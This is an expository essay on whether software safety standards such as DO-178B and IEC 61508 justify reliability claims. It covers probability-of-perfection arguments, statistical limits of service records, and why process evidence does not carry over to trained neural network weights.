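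The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of October 2018 and March 2019 belong to the same group. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) lists what went wrong in the design and certification of MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could override the pilots without telling them it had engaged. Boeing's training and flight manuals did not adequately explain it. Boeing's safety analyses underestimated the risk, and the American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. None of these problems was a coding error in the ordinary sense, so the accidents don't contradict Daniels and Tudor's claim.

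Whether the exclusion is fair depends on the question. DO-178B is meant to make software implement the requirements allocated to it, and its record at that is very good. But a passenger or regulator who reads an integrity level as a failure probability wants to know how often the function will do something dangerous, for any reason. The 737 MAX had two accidents from one cause in less than five months. At 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, two such accidents should take about two billion flight hours, or 228 years of continuous flying by a thousand aircraft.

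If analysts underestimate the severity of the worst failure condition, the software gets too low a level. The developers can then satisfy every objective for that level and still do less work than the real hazard requires.

Others tend to omit the qualification about requirements when they cite the record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems, presents DO-178 as a model. It reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard, and it credits the standard for this. A reader could easily take that claim to cover the 737 MAX. Crediting the standard for the safety record also requires a further argument.

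One rival explanation is that pilots have kept software failures from becoming accidents. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, worries that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose. He cites a Boeing 777 that upset in flight after its air data and inertial unit failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Accident counts can leave out such failures. If pilots get less practice at flying by hand, or if designers give the software more authority, the same failure rate could produce more accidents.

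The people who do the work may also explain the safety record. Daniels quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thinks the standard seems effective, probably because its prescriptions come from experience and companies follow them diligently. But Rushby adds that safety culture, experience and conservatism may also contribute, and he fears that outsourcing will erode them. A new company could then meet every objective without matching the older companies' safety record.

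### What would make the record evidence for the process

Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but their first condition for crediting the process is proof that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹, which is very hard to provide. Software differs between aircraft types, so an analyst can't add up the flight hours of all jets and credit every program with the total.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years without a catastrophic software failure. Those 30 million hours give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 10⁻⁹ would take the same fleet a thousand years without a failure. The type may well have met its 10⁻⁹ target, but its service history can't establish that.

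A long list of proven successes would still leave some doubt about the next aircraft type. If fifty types had all demonstrably met 10⁻⁹ per hour, a simple statistical rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the list would give the next type about a 2% chance of missing the target. If a type that misses has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that chance alone adds 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the expected rate, which is twice the target. This helps explain why Littlewood and Strigini would still want evidence from testing and operation of the new type.

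They do think that evidence of good practice can validly support an argument for high reliability, but they object to leaving its contribution vague. If the record gives a regulator 98% confidence in a new type, the regulator can look for further evidence to cover the remaining 2%, such as a period of restricted service. A statement that compliance "has been sufficient" doesn't indicate how much more evidence is needed.

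### Comparing Level A with Level B

The accident record can't show whether Level A methods are better than Level B methods, because it doesn't separate the two. Some military aircraft software made a comparison possible. Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, reported on it in the defence software journal *CrossTalk* (2003). His article grew out of a conference paper, *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001).

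Analysts used static analysis to count anomalies in the code of flight controls, engine controls, fuel management, brakes and other systems, in programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. He concluded that even the extensive testing required at Level A, which includes MC/DC, doesn't remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. He also mentions surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run, at both levels.

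The differences between programming languages were enormous by comparison:

| Language | Anomalies per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| C, worst program | 500 |
| C, average range | 26 to 167 |
| C, best program, generated automatically | 12.5 |
| Ada, average | 25 |
| Ada, best program, generated automatically | 4.8 |
| SPARK, a subset of Ada | 4 |

If the comparison between levels were sound, it would be evidence against the expectation that Level A software fails a hundred times less often than Level B software. Daniels cites it as such in his 2014 paper, after noting that nobody has published the defect rate achieved at Level A or any difference in defect rates between the five levels.

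Daniels, who also worked on the project, has since undermined the comparison. He led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, which examined about half the software. In a November 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, titled *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, he identified the aircraft as the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport, and warned that much of the static analysis took place before the suppliers had finished testing. Daniels (2019) called the analysis flawed in *Thorough Test Suite?*. As he remembers it, most of the code had not been through the full DO-178B verification process.

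German describes the analysis as retrospective, so the two accounts don't fit together well. If Daniels is right, the comparison fails. Level A differs from Level B mainly in how thoroughly developers test the code and how independently others check it, so analysts who examined the code before most of that work was done would expect to find no difference, however much that work later improved the code.

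The anomaly count also combines trivial defects with dangerous ones. According to Daniels, the categories ranged from defects that affected safety of flight to spelling mistakes in the documents. German puts the share with safety implications at about 1%. A program of 10,000 lines with 25 anomalies per thousand lines would have 250 anomalies, of which two or three would matter for safety. Level A methods could halve that number and hardly change the total, so even a sound finding that the totals were equal would not show whether those methods reduce dangerous defects.

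The variation between programs is more informative, though it doesn't show that changing the language would fix a bad program. Daniels personally analyzed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, and found that its code didn't match its design and its design didn't match its requirements. He understands that Lockheed cancelled the supplier's contract. At the other extreme, Lockheed wrote the mission computer's software, the only SPARK program, with help from Praxis, a British company that specialized in that language. The best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program. Competent suppliers may choose better languages as well as write better code, in which case the choice of supplier would matter more than the level a standard assigns.

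### From a good process to a good product

In 2001 the computer scientist John McDermid asked how much evidence there was that risk varies with the integrity level. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) quotes his answer, that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. "At minimum the assumption seems questionable," he wrote, while acknowledging that his assessment wasn't conclusive. The lack of evidence doesn't show that failure rates are the same across levels, particularly when companies keep their failure data to themselves. But developers have to spend a great deal to follow standards that rest on this assumption, so it is fair to ask the standards' defenders for positive evidence.

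Habli and colleagues describe a large "inductive gap" between the failure rate that a safety function needs and confidence in the process that produced its software. They explain it with two kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate expresses *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance, since nobody knows when the next input that triggers a failure will arrive. Compliance with a standard reduces *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. For example, an assessor who has read the review records knows more about the program than one who hasn't. A project that can't measure the failure rate and cites its process instead has exchanged aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty. Habli and colleagues argue that it then has to justify that its confidence is in proportion to the required rate.

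Habli and colleagues accept that a rigorous process makes its outputs trustworthy, but deny that trustworthy outputs necessarily show that the safety function works. For example, a rigorous process can give an assessor good reason to trust the test records for the pressure vessel's program, which has a mistyped limit. But accurate records of tests at 5 and 90 bar are no evidence that the valve closes at 9 bar.

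Their remedy is to argue from the product. For the vessel, the argument would start with the claim that the valve closes whenever the pressure passes 8 bar. The engineers would ask how the software could make that claim false, such as through a wrong limit, a stale sensor reading or a late command, and look for evidence against each. Checking for a wrong limit would include a test at 9 bar. McDermid was also working on evidence about the product as an alternative to prescribed processes.

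Engineers are more likely to find the mistake by making an argument of this kind than by following a list of techniques. But the argument doesn't produce a failure rate, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a function and its integrity are not equivalent measures. They require confidence to be in proportion to the required rate, but someone must still decide how much evidence is enough for 10⁻⁷ and how much more is needed for 10⁻⁸.

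In February 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones asked the safety engineers' mailing list what evidence there was that following a process leads to reliable code. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, was astonished that anyone with software expertise would deny that it does. He cited the whole project history of Praxis and the companies that later absorbed it, as well as the operating history of modern airliners. His most specific example is Tokeneer, an access control system that Praxis developed with the American National Security Agency and tried to make free of bugs. Ladkin remembers that it had about 10,000 lines of code and that two bugs were found later.

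Two known bugs in 10,000 lines is 0.2 per thousand lines, compared with the three per thousand that Bishop gives for good commercial practice. Daniels reports that Praxis typically left fewer than one per thousand. Praxis used formal methods of a kind that IEC highly recommends where the reliability requirement is high. These figures are evidence that some methods the tables recommend for the higher integrity levels leave few faults when experts use them. They don't show that an ordinary supplier following the same tables would get the same results. They are also counts of faults, not failures, and one fault on a common input can cause more failures than a hundred on rare ones.

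### Experiments that could settle it

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what it would mean for them to work. *Software Safety Arguments* gives some reasons for this: investigators have trouble detecting software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the software has to be so safe that failures are very rare.

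In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Liu and Ma of Idaho National Laboratory used operating experience to examine the reliability of digital control systems. Such data could be used to compare failure rates between integrity levels if each record also included the software's level and some indication of its size and purpose.

Daniels doubts that industry would release the service history of its DO-178B software, or even that anyone has compiled it, so he proposes an experiment on existing code. OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts internet traffic, might be suitable. One team would verify it to Level D, and another to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and then Level A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show how much each level adds for the effort it takes.

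The step from B to A would be the most useful because the same team would be working on the same code, so differences between suppliers couldn't explain the result. But the team would also know the code better by then, which might help it find defects that the Level A objectives alone would have missed. The experiment also couldn't measure how a strict standard affects the way people write code, since the code would already exist. The researchers would still have to determine which defects could cause a dangerous failure, and how often.

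*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness (2014)* proposes asking certifiers to consider 100 systems that met all seven objectives in one part of DO-178C, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of a flaw in the detailed requirements those objectives cover. Researchers could then check how many such systems had been in use and never failed in that way. If certifiers expected one in 100 to fail and ten already had, they would have been relying on the objectives too much. If none had failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because some systems might contain flaws that nothing had triggered yet.

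Companies under pressure to cut costs argue that some DO-178B objectives are unnecessary, and they may be partly right. Daniels worries that, without knowing why the standard works, the industry could drop an activity that matters and discover the mistake through an accident.

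## Reading a level as the probability that dangerous faults are absent

Most of what developers do under a SIL 3 process is meant to prevent faults or find them, so their records are better evidence of whether faults remain than of a failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, formally described how to use such evidence. An assessor first judges the probability that the program has no dangerous fault, then uses it to calculate the probability that the program will run without a dangerous failure.

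This interpretation would join the two readings of an integrity level. The level prescribes a process, the process gives grounds for believing that dangerous faults are absent, and that belief implies something about failures. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini develop the idea for civil aviation in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They consider whether the extra objectives at higher software levels justify a belief in fewer faults or a stronger belief in one fixed property. They choose the second answer, with "no dangerous faults" as the property, because it leads to manageable mathematics. On this view, SIL 4 methods have to make an assessor more confident than SIL 1 methods do that the software will never fail dangerously, but they don't have to make it fail a thousand times less often.

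IEC already describes systematic capability as a measure of confidence, without giving it a number. The proposal would supply one.

### What the probability refers to

The *probability of perfection* is the probability that software contains no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. A program that is perfect in this sense may still be slow or display misspelled messages. Daniels and Tudor are right that any particular program either has a dangerous fault or doesn't, and the probability is an assessor's degree of belief that it doesn't.

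The probability of perfection can also describe a frequency. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) imagine all the programs that one development process might have produced for the same problem. The probability of perfection is the chance that the process produces a program with no dangerous faults. An engineer can estimate a program's probability of failure on demand (PFD) by running it on many demands. To estimate the probability of perfection, she would ideally know how many earlier programs from the same process were perfect.

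The operational profile matters less here than it does for a PFD. If the vessel's program handles every possible sequence of pressures and dropouts correctly, it is perfect at both the plant with loose wiring and the plant with new sensors. The claim can still apply when the program is used elsewhere, as long as the range of inputs and the required responses stay the same. A new kind of input, like the flight path on which the Ariane 5 software failed, requires a new judgment.

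### The survival bound

Let P be the probability that the program is perfect, and let q be the highest PFD it could have if it is imperfect. Suppose it faces n independent demands.

1. With probability P the program is perfect, and it survives all n demands for certain.
2. With probability 1 − P it is imperfect. It then survives each demand with probability at least 1 − q, and all n with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ.

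Adding the two cases gives

chance of no dangerous failure in n demands ≥ P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays where it is. P is therefore a floor under the chance of survival, however long the program runs. The table shows this for a q of 10⁻⁴:

| Demands | P = 0 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
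| 10,000 | 36.8% | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| 100,000 | Below 0.01% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 90.0% | 99.0% |

An engineer who relies on the PFD alone needs a value of about 10⁻⁵ to be 90% sure that the software will handle 10,000 demands without failing. Demonstrating that PFD at 95% confidence takes 300,000 tests without a failure. For a life ten times as long, she needs a PFD ten times lower. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a P of 0.9 gives the same 90% for a life of any length.

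The difference is greatest for a fleet of aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014, and a successful type might make a billion. American regulators say their 10⁻⁹ target means that nobody expects the failure during the entire life of all airplanes of one type. Nobody can show by testing that software meets 10⁻⁹, but a P of 0.99 would give a 99% chance that the software never causes such a failure, however many flights the fleet makes.

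A high probability of perfection, P, isn't enough by itself, because the program could still fail often if it is imperfect. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software that has a 90% chance of being perfect but otherwise fails on 1% of flights. On average, that is one failure in every 1,000 flights, which no regulator would accept. The assessor also needs some evidence that q, the probability that an imperfect program fails, is small.

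### What a failure-free record adds

A modest test record can supply that evidence. Software that fails on 1% of flights has less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through 1,000 test flights. After r demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance of surviving m more, for an imperfect program with PFD q:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ʳ].

Nobody knows q, so the assessor would normally have to say how likely each possible value is, and few people could defend such a distribution. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that she doesn't need one. For any distribution, the chance of survival is at least what the formula gives for one particular value of q, which she can calculate. This worst-case value is neither very high nor very low, because a very bad program would probably have failed already and a nearly perfect one will probably not fail soon. If P is 0.9 and the program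 has handled 1,000 demands without failure, the worst q for the next 1,000 is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, and the program has at least a 97% chance of surviving them.

Assumptions that look cautious can give a much more optimistic answer than the worst case. Suppose the assessor assumes that, if the program is imperfect, every PFD from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Before any testing this is extremely pessimistic, since an imperfect program would fail on half its demands on average. But it also means that a few successes rule out most imperfect programs. After 1,000 clean demands with a P of 0.9, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is about 0.006% under this assumption, while the worst case is 2.6%, more than 400 times as high.

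For the pressure vessel, whose trip needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the method shows how much of the work P does. These are the clean tests needed to bring the average PFD down to the target, in the worst case for q:

| P before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 2,200 |
| 0.5 | About 560 |
| 0.9 | About 80 |

Without any prior belief that dangerous faults are absent, 95% confidence in the target takes 6,000 tests, though a confidence bound isn't quite the same as an average. Raising P, the probability that dangerous faults are absent, from 0.5 to 0.9 saves about 480 tests. A rig that simulates one demand a minute can run those in eight hours, so the owner would do better to run them than to argue about P. Arguing about P is worthwhile when nobody can run enough tests.

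An aircraft type may make about 1,000 test flights before certification, compared with perhaps a billion in service. Rushby and his co-authors argue that a certifier initially needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in all billion flights. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. They call this "bootstrapping" and contend that it is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in practice.

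According to their rule of thumb, if P is above 0.9, the chance of survival stays well above the floor as long as the clean record covers at least a tenth of all flights, past and predicted. "Well above" is generous, because with a P of 0.9 and exactly a tenth, the worst-case chance is 93%, only three points above the 90% floor.

The guaranteed figures are also far from the regulators' target. With a P of 0.99 and 1,000 clean test flights, the worst-case chance of a catastrophic failure in the next 9,000 flights is about 0.7%. At the target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, with one-hour flights, it would be about one in 100,000. The true chance may be much lower than the worst case. The theory explains how confidence could reasonably grow in service, but it does not show that a new aircraft meets its target on the first day.

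Bootstrapping also depends on what people do after a failure. One dangerous failure caused by the software reduces P to zero, and a cautious assessor must then assume that q is high. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this sensitivity an advantage, though they expect some readers to find the method too fragile. When a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, engineers normally withdraw it, repair it and assess the result as a new product. Otherwise they have to show that the design wasn't to blame or that the fault will cause failures rarely enough to tolerate.

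### A second channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) apply the idea to protection systems like the pair at Sizewell B. One channel is complex and has a known PFD, and the other is so simple that it may be perfect. They pessimistically assume that the simple channel, if imperfect, fails whenever the complex one does. Even so, the system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. The simple channel is either perfect or not, whatever the demand, so it is no more likely to be imperfect on the demands that defeat the complex channel. An engineer who knows the two probabilities can therefore multiply them, which she can't safely do with two PFDs. A PFD of 10⁻³ and a 10⁻² chance of imperfection give 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby add another 10⁻⁵ for causes that could defeat both channels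 and for links between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

### From a count of faults to a SIL

Bishop attaches this kind of reasoning directly to the SIL scale, using a bound on the failure rate that he developed with Robin Bloomfield:

failure rate ≤ N × d / (e × T).

N is the expected number of dangerous faults in the program when its final testing begins. T is the length of that testing in hours, under the operational profile of real use. The symbol d is the number of failures a fault causes before somebody corrects it, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

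Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, derive the bound one fault at a time. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of f per hour, and the developers correct it at its first failure. The chance that it survives T hours of testing is e⁻ᶠᵀ, so on average it adds f × e⁻ᶠᵀ to the later failure rate. If f is high, testing will almost certainly expose the fault and the developers will correct it. If f is very low, the fault adds little even if it survives. A fault adds the most when f is 1/T, a rate at which testers would expect to see about one failure in T hours. Such a fault has a 37% chance of surviving and adds 1/(eT) on average, so N faults together add at most N/(eT). If each fault has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it, T/d replaces T and the bound becomes Nd/(eT).

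The bound assumes that the operational profile doesn't change, that correcting one fault doesn't change the others, and that no two faults cause failures on the same inputs. It doesn't require knowing how often any fault causes a failure.

For one dangerous fault and 10,000 hours of testing, the bound on the failure rate is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high for SIL 1. To meet SIL 1 with the same amount of testing, the expected number of dangerous faults, N, therefore has to be below one. An N of 0.1 could mean that nine out of ten such programs have no dangerous fault and the tenth has one. The probability that a program has no dangerous faults is at least 1 − N.

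Bishop turned the bound around to find the largest N that each SIL allows after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, of testing in which the team corrects every fault at its first failure. The last column of the table adds the largest program that would stay within that N if the process left five dangerous faults per million lines, which is roughly what Bishop's figures for a SIL 1 process imply:

| SIL | Highest failure rate, per hour | Expected dangerous faults, at most | Probability of perfection, at least | Largest program, in lines |
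|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 0.73 | 54,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 0.973 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 0.9973 | 540 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 54 |

A team could use the same techniques on all four programs and earn four different levels. Every value of N in the table also falls by a factor of ten if testing lasts 1,000 hours instead of 10,000, or if a fault typically causes ten failures before anyone corrects it. So no single list of techniques can correspond to a single failure rate.

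Bishop suggests IEC could even replace the lists with targets for N. Developers would choose their own methods and provide evidence that those methods leave few enough dangerous faults in a program of that size. A SIL 3 label on software would then mean the expected number of dangerous faults was no more than 0.0027. He calls this a novel interpretation, but thinks it may be closer to the original purpose of the levels, which was to avoid dangerous systematic failures.

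Believing that N is below one greatly changes predictions. After T hours without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no opinion, gives a 50% chance of another T hours without one and a 1% chance of another 100T. With an N of 0.1, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that these chances are at least 97.5% and 90.5%. They warn that it is hard to be sure an estimate of N is close to the truth, particularly when it is below one, and suggest testing for long enough to cover one fault even when the assessor strongly believes there are none. That would take about 37,000 hours for SIL 1 and about 37 million for SIL 4.

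### The validation proposed in 2014

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini presented their theory in Newcastle in May 2014 at a workshop on how to find out whether software safety standards work. Graydon and Holloway (2015) reported on the discussion for NASA. The theory needs the length of the clean record, the number of future flights, and P. The first two are easy to find, so the proposed research concentrated on P.

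The researchers planned first to survey certifiers about one group of DO-178C objectives at a time and check the answers against service records. Next they would combine the estimates into one value of P for the whole standard and calculate how confidence would grow with a realistic fleet. Finally they would ask certifiers whether they found the completed model believable. If they did, the researchers would look for better evidence for the values of P, such as historical data on individual methods.

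A high P for the whole standard would be hard to justify, because the doubts about each group add up. If certifiers thought each of ten groups left a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, P could be as low as 0.9.

Nobody appears to have published results from the experiment. In 2022, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a rough estimate of the probability that DO-178B or DO-178C achieves its goal "would fit well in such reasoning", but didn't offer one. The theory is therefore still a consistent account of what certifiers might believe, but its most important quantity has no measured value.

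### Where P would come from

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to justify a value of P. An organization can point to earlier products that it developed in the same way and that proved free of faults. Or it can estimate how many faults the program had before verification and what share of them verification catches. If a team expects an average of 0.5 dangerous faults in a program and its proofs catch 98% of them, an average of 0.01 remain, so P is at least 0.99.

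Both arguments assume that somebody knows how many faults earlier products contained, but a product may run for years without failing and still have a fault that nothing has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo reply that the argument doesn't require this knowledge. A long record without failures shows that a product's PFD is either zero or very close to it, and the formula still gives useful results if "perfect" is replaced by "has a PFD close to zero".

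Zhao and colleagues worked out how much a company's earlier products can teach an assessor. In a simplified example, she begins with a 5% doubt that the company's process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time. An imperfect program is assumed to fail on one demand in 1,000:

| Earlier products | Clean demands on each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
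| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

After 10,000 demands without a failure, a program almost certainly doesn't fail as often as once in 1,000, so further demands add almost nothing. More products help, because each is another sample of what the process produces, but few companies have built 50 similar safety systems. If imperfect programs fail only once in a million demands, ten products with 10,000 failure-free demands each barely reduce the doubt, to 4.96%.

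The products must also be similar enough to count as random samples from one process. Zhao and colleagues find this convincing for a product line that one team develops with the same tools and under similar budgets and deadlines. They find it much less convincing for all software of a certain size that different companies have developed to the same level of a standard, because some companies are better than others. The evidence therefore supports a value of P for a particular team's process, but a standards committee can't assign that value to all SIL 3 software.

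Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work isn't widely available. For now they recommend the approach to organizations that collect good data on their own products, and to regulators who want to see how much of a supplier's prediction depends on assumptions.

### Whether assessors can judge it

Without such data, P is an expert's opinion. People estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts in critical software see comparatively few products and seldom learn the true PFD of the reliable ones. They use this to argue against asking experts for a complete distribution of q. It is also a reason to doubt an expert's P, since she seldom learns whether a program she judged perfect was.

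Their method limits the damage by requiring only one number from the assessor and assuming the worst about the rest. That number still matters a great deal, because it sets the floor on the predicted chance that a program never fails. Suppose an assessor gives a P of 0.99 to many programs, but only 90% of them are perfect. Over a long enough life, ten times as many will fail as she predicted.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a simple, formally verified channel. They also concede that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so they have "little idea" what values assessors would choose.

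Researchers could feasibly check the values in Bishop's table only at the bottom of the scale. Even if they could tell for certain whether a program was perfect, they would need a run of about ten perfect programs from one process to show with 95% confidence that it meets the SIL 1 figure of 0.73. They would need about 1,100 for SIL 3 and about 10,000 for SIL 4. The same arithmetic makes very low failure rates impossible to demonstrate by testing, where the run consists of demands instead of programs. A more modest P, such as 0.9, avoids the problem if a growing service record supports it, but the claim then depends on that record as well as on P, so the level alone can't express it.

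### Perfect by which requirements

Software can match its specification and still be dangerous, as on the 737 MAX. Littlewood and Rushby use the word "perfection" instead of "correctness" for this reason. They judge a program by whether it can cause a critical failure identified in the whole system's safety analysis, not by its own detailed requirements. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* similarly defines perfection as correctness relative to the system's safety claims.

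In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London suffered engine failures over Europe because the tanks feeding those engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. The one rated healthier had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device's signal unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health. The mistake was in the requirements for several components, so checking each program against those requirements wouldn't have revealed it.

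The definition deals with the objection in principle, since a program with unsafe requirements isn't perfect. But it makes P harder to justify, because much of the process evidence concerns whether code matches its specification. Strigini and Povyakalo note that a subcontractor may reasonably claim only that its software does what the contract specifies, and whoever builds the complete system must account for the rest. If an assessor is 99% sure that the code meets its specification and 95% sure that the specification is safe, she can claim a P of 0.94, and proving the code perfectly would raise it only to 0.95.

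## Why process evidence does not carry over to trained weights

An assessor can judge how likely hand-written code is to meet its specification. She can't do this for the weights of a trained component, because nobody wrote a specification of what they should be.

Suppose a driverless shuttle uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians ahead so that it can brake. The detector consists of *inference code* and a file of millions of numbers, called weights. The inference code is an ordinary program of perhaps a few thousand lines. It reads an image, combines it with the weights by multiplication and addition, and outputs the positions of any pedestrians. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs largely matched the labels people had given example images, and the weights are now frozen. With different weights, the same code could detect traffic cones.

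ISO and IEC make the same distinction in TR 5469, their joint technical report on AI and functional safety, published as *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2024). India adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). They compare a model without its weights to a software library or a compiler, which contains little knowledge of what the application is for. In a trained model, the weights contain that knowledge.

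The detector's failures are systematic. A frozen network does the same arithmetic every time, so if it misses a person in one image, every copy will miss her whenever that exact image recurs. IEC's defense against systematic failures is a rigorous development process, which would seem to make its tables of techniques the right tool. But according to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, the methods for building AI are very different from those that safety standards recommend. This leaves a gap that developers have to fill with other safety arguments. The table follows the detector through seven steps of a conventional process and gives what each one can establish:

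| Step | Hand-written code | Inference code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | What the program must do for each kind of input | What arithmetic the code must do, how accurately and how fast | A goal, such as "detect pedestrians", with examples instead of a definition |
| Traceability | Which lines and tests meet each requirement | The same | Which images represent each requirement, but not which weights |
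| Design review | Whether the structure can meet the requirements | The same | Whether the network's layout and training data look sensible |
| Code review | Whether each line does what the designer intended | The same | Nothing, since no document gives the right value for a weight |
| Structural coverage | Which parts of the program the tests have exercised | The same, though a few images may exercise all of it | Nothing about which scenes the network can handle |
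| Static analysis | Whether the code has errors such as division by zero | The same | Very little, except in relatively simple networks |
| Testing against requirements | Whether the program is right on the tested inputs and others it treats alike | Whether the arithmetic is right | How often the network errs on images like those tested |

### Requirements and traceability

The pressure vessel's programmer could write the requirement "close the valve above 8 bar" as one comparison, but nobody can do that for "detect every pedestrian on the road". ISO/IEC uses the pedestrian example and asks how anyone could clearly define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. The developers would also have to decide how to treat a person lying down, a child half hidden by a parked car, and a life-size photograph on a bus shelter.

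In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list how the car's radar and laser sensors classified her in the last 5.6 seconds: as a vehicle, then "other", then alternating between the two, then a bicycle, then unknown, and finally a bicycle again. The list does not include "pedestrian". Because the label kept changing, the software never determined where she was going. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a poor method of combining the sensors, but the case also shows how easily the categories in a requirement can fail to cover a real person.

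In machine learning, the training data and the *loss function*, a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are, take the place of a specification. Developers can still write requirements for the data. ISO/IEC gives the example of a set of daytime images from different types of road in different weather. Two people label each image independently, and a third relabels a random 10%. An assessor can check all of this, and it is worth checking because wrong labels are a leading cause of errors in training. But good data doesn't guarantee that the network learns what the developers intended.

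Some requirements can be more exact. Existing standards for safety sensors define person detection in measurable terms, such as a number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a given tolerance, and ISO/IEC points out that these apply to any technology. In 2019, Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, who studied the safety of machine learning in cars, proposed a compromise in which developers would write partial specifications covering only the safety-critical properties. One such property might be that a person can't vanish between consecutive images. Requirements like these give testers something to check, but they don't determine the weights.

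For a trained model, requirements can be traced only as far as the data. In the vessel's program, an engineer can follow the 8 bar requirement to the line that contains the limit and to the test at 9 bar. For the detector, she can follow "wheelchair users at dusk" to 500 training images and 50 test images, but not to particular weights, because every training image can affect any of them.

This also makes repairs harder to assess. Conventional developers usually design the protections against different risks so that they don't interfere with each other and can be checked separately. Correcting the vessel's limit from 80 to 8, for example, doesn't change the code that checks the sensor. ISO/IEC warns that in a trained model, images added to deal with one risk can change how the network deals with others. If the team adds more images of wheelchair users and retrains, the new detector may be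 worse at recognizing children, so the team has to test everything again.

### Reviews, coverage and static analysis

A code reviewer who sees a limit of 80 can look up the specification and find that it should be 8. There is no such reference value for a trained weight of 0.0371, and the weight isn't right or wrong by itself because its effect depends on millions of others.

Design reviewers can do a little more, such as ask why the network has so many layers, how these connect, and whether the training images suit the places where the shuttle will run. IEC limits the size of conventional software modules, and ISO/IEC suggests counting a network's nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. A smaller network may be less sensitive to slight changes in its input. But reviewers can't tell from the network's layout whether it responds to the shape of a person or, say, to the stripes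 of a pedestrian crossing.

Structural coverage is useful for hand-written code because a gap in it points to something the testers forgot. If no test has executed the lines that handle a sensor dropout, nobody has tested a dropout. ISO/IEC explains that a conventional program's structure partly matches that of the problem it solves, and most trained models lack this match.

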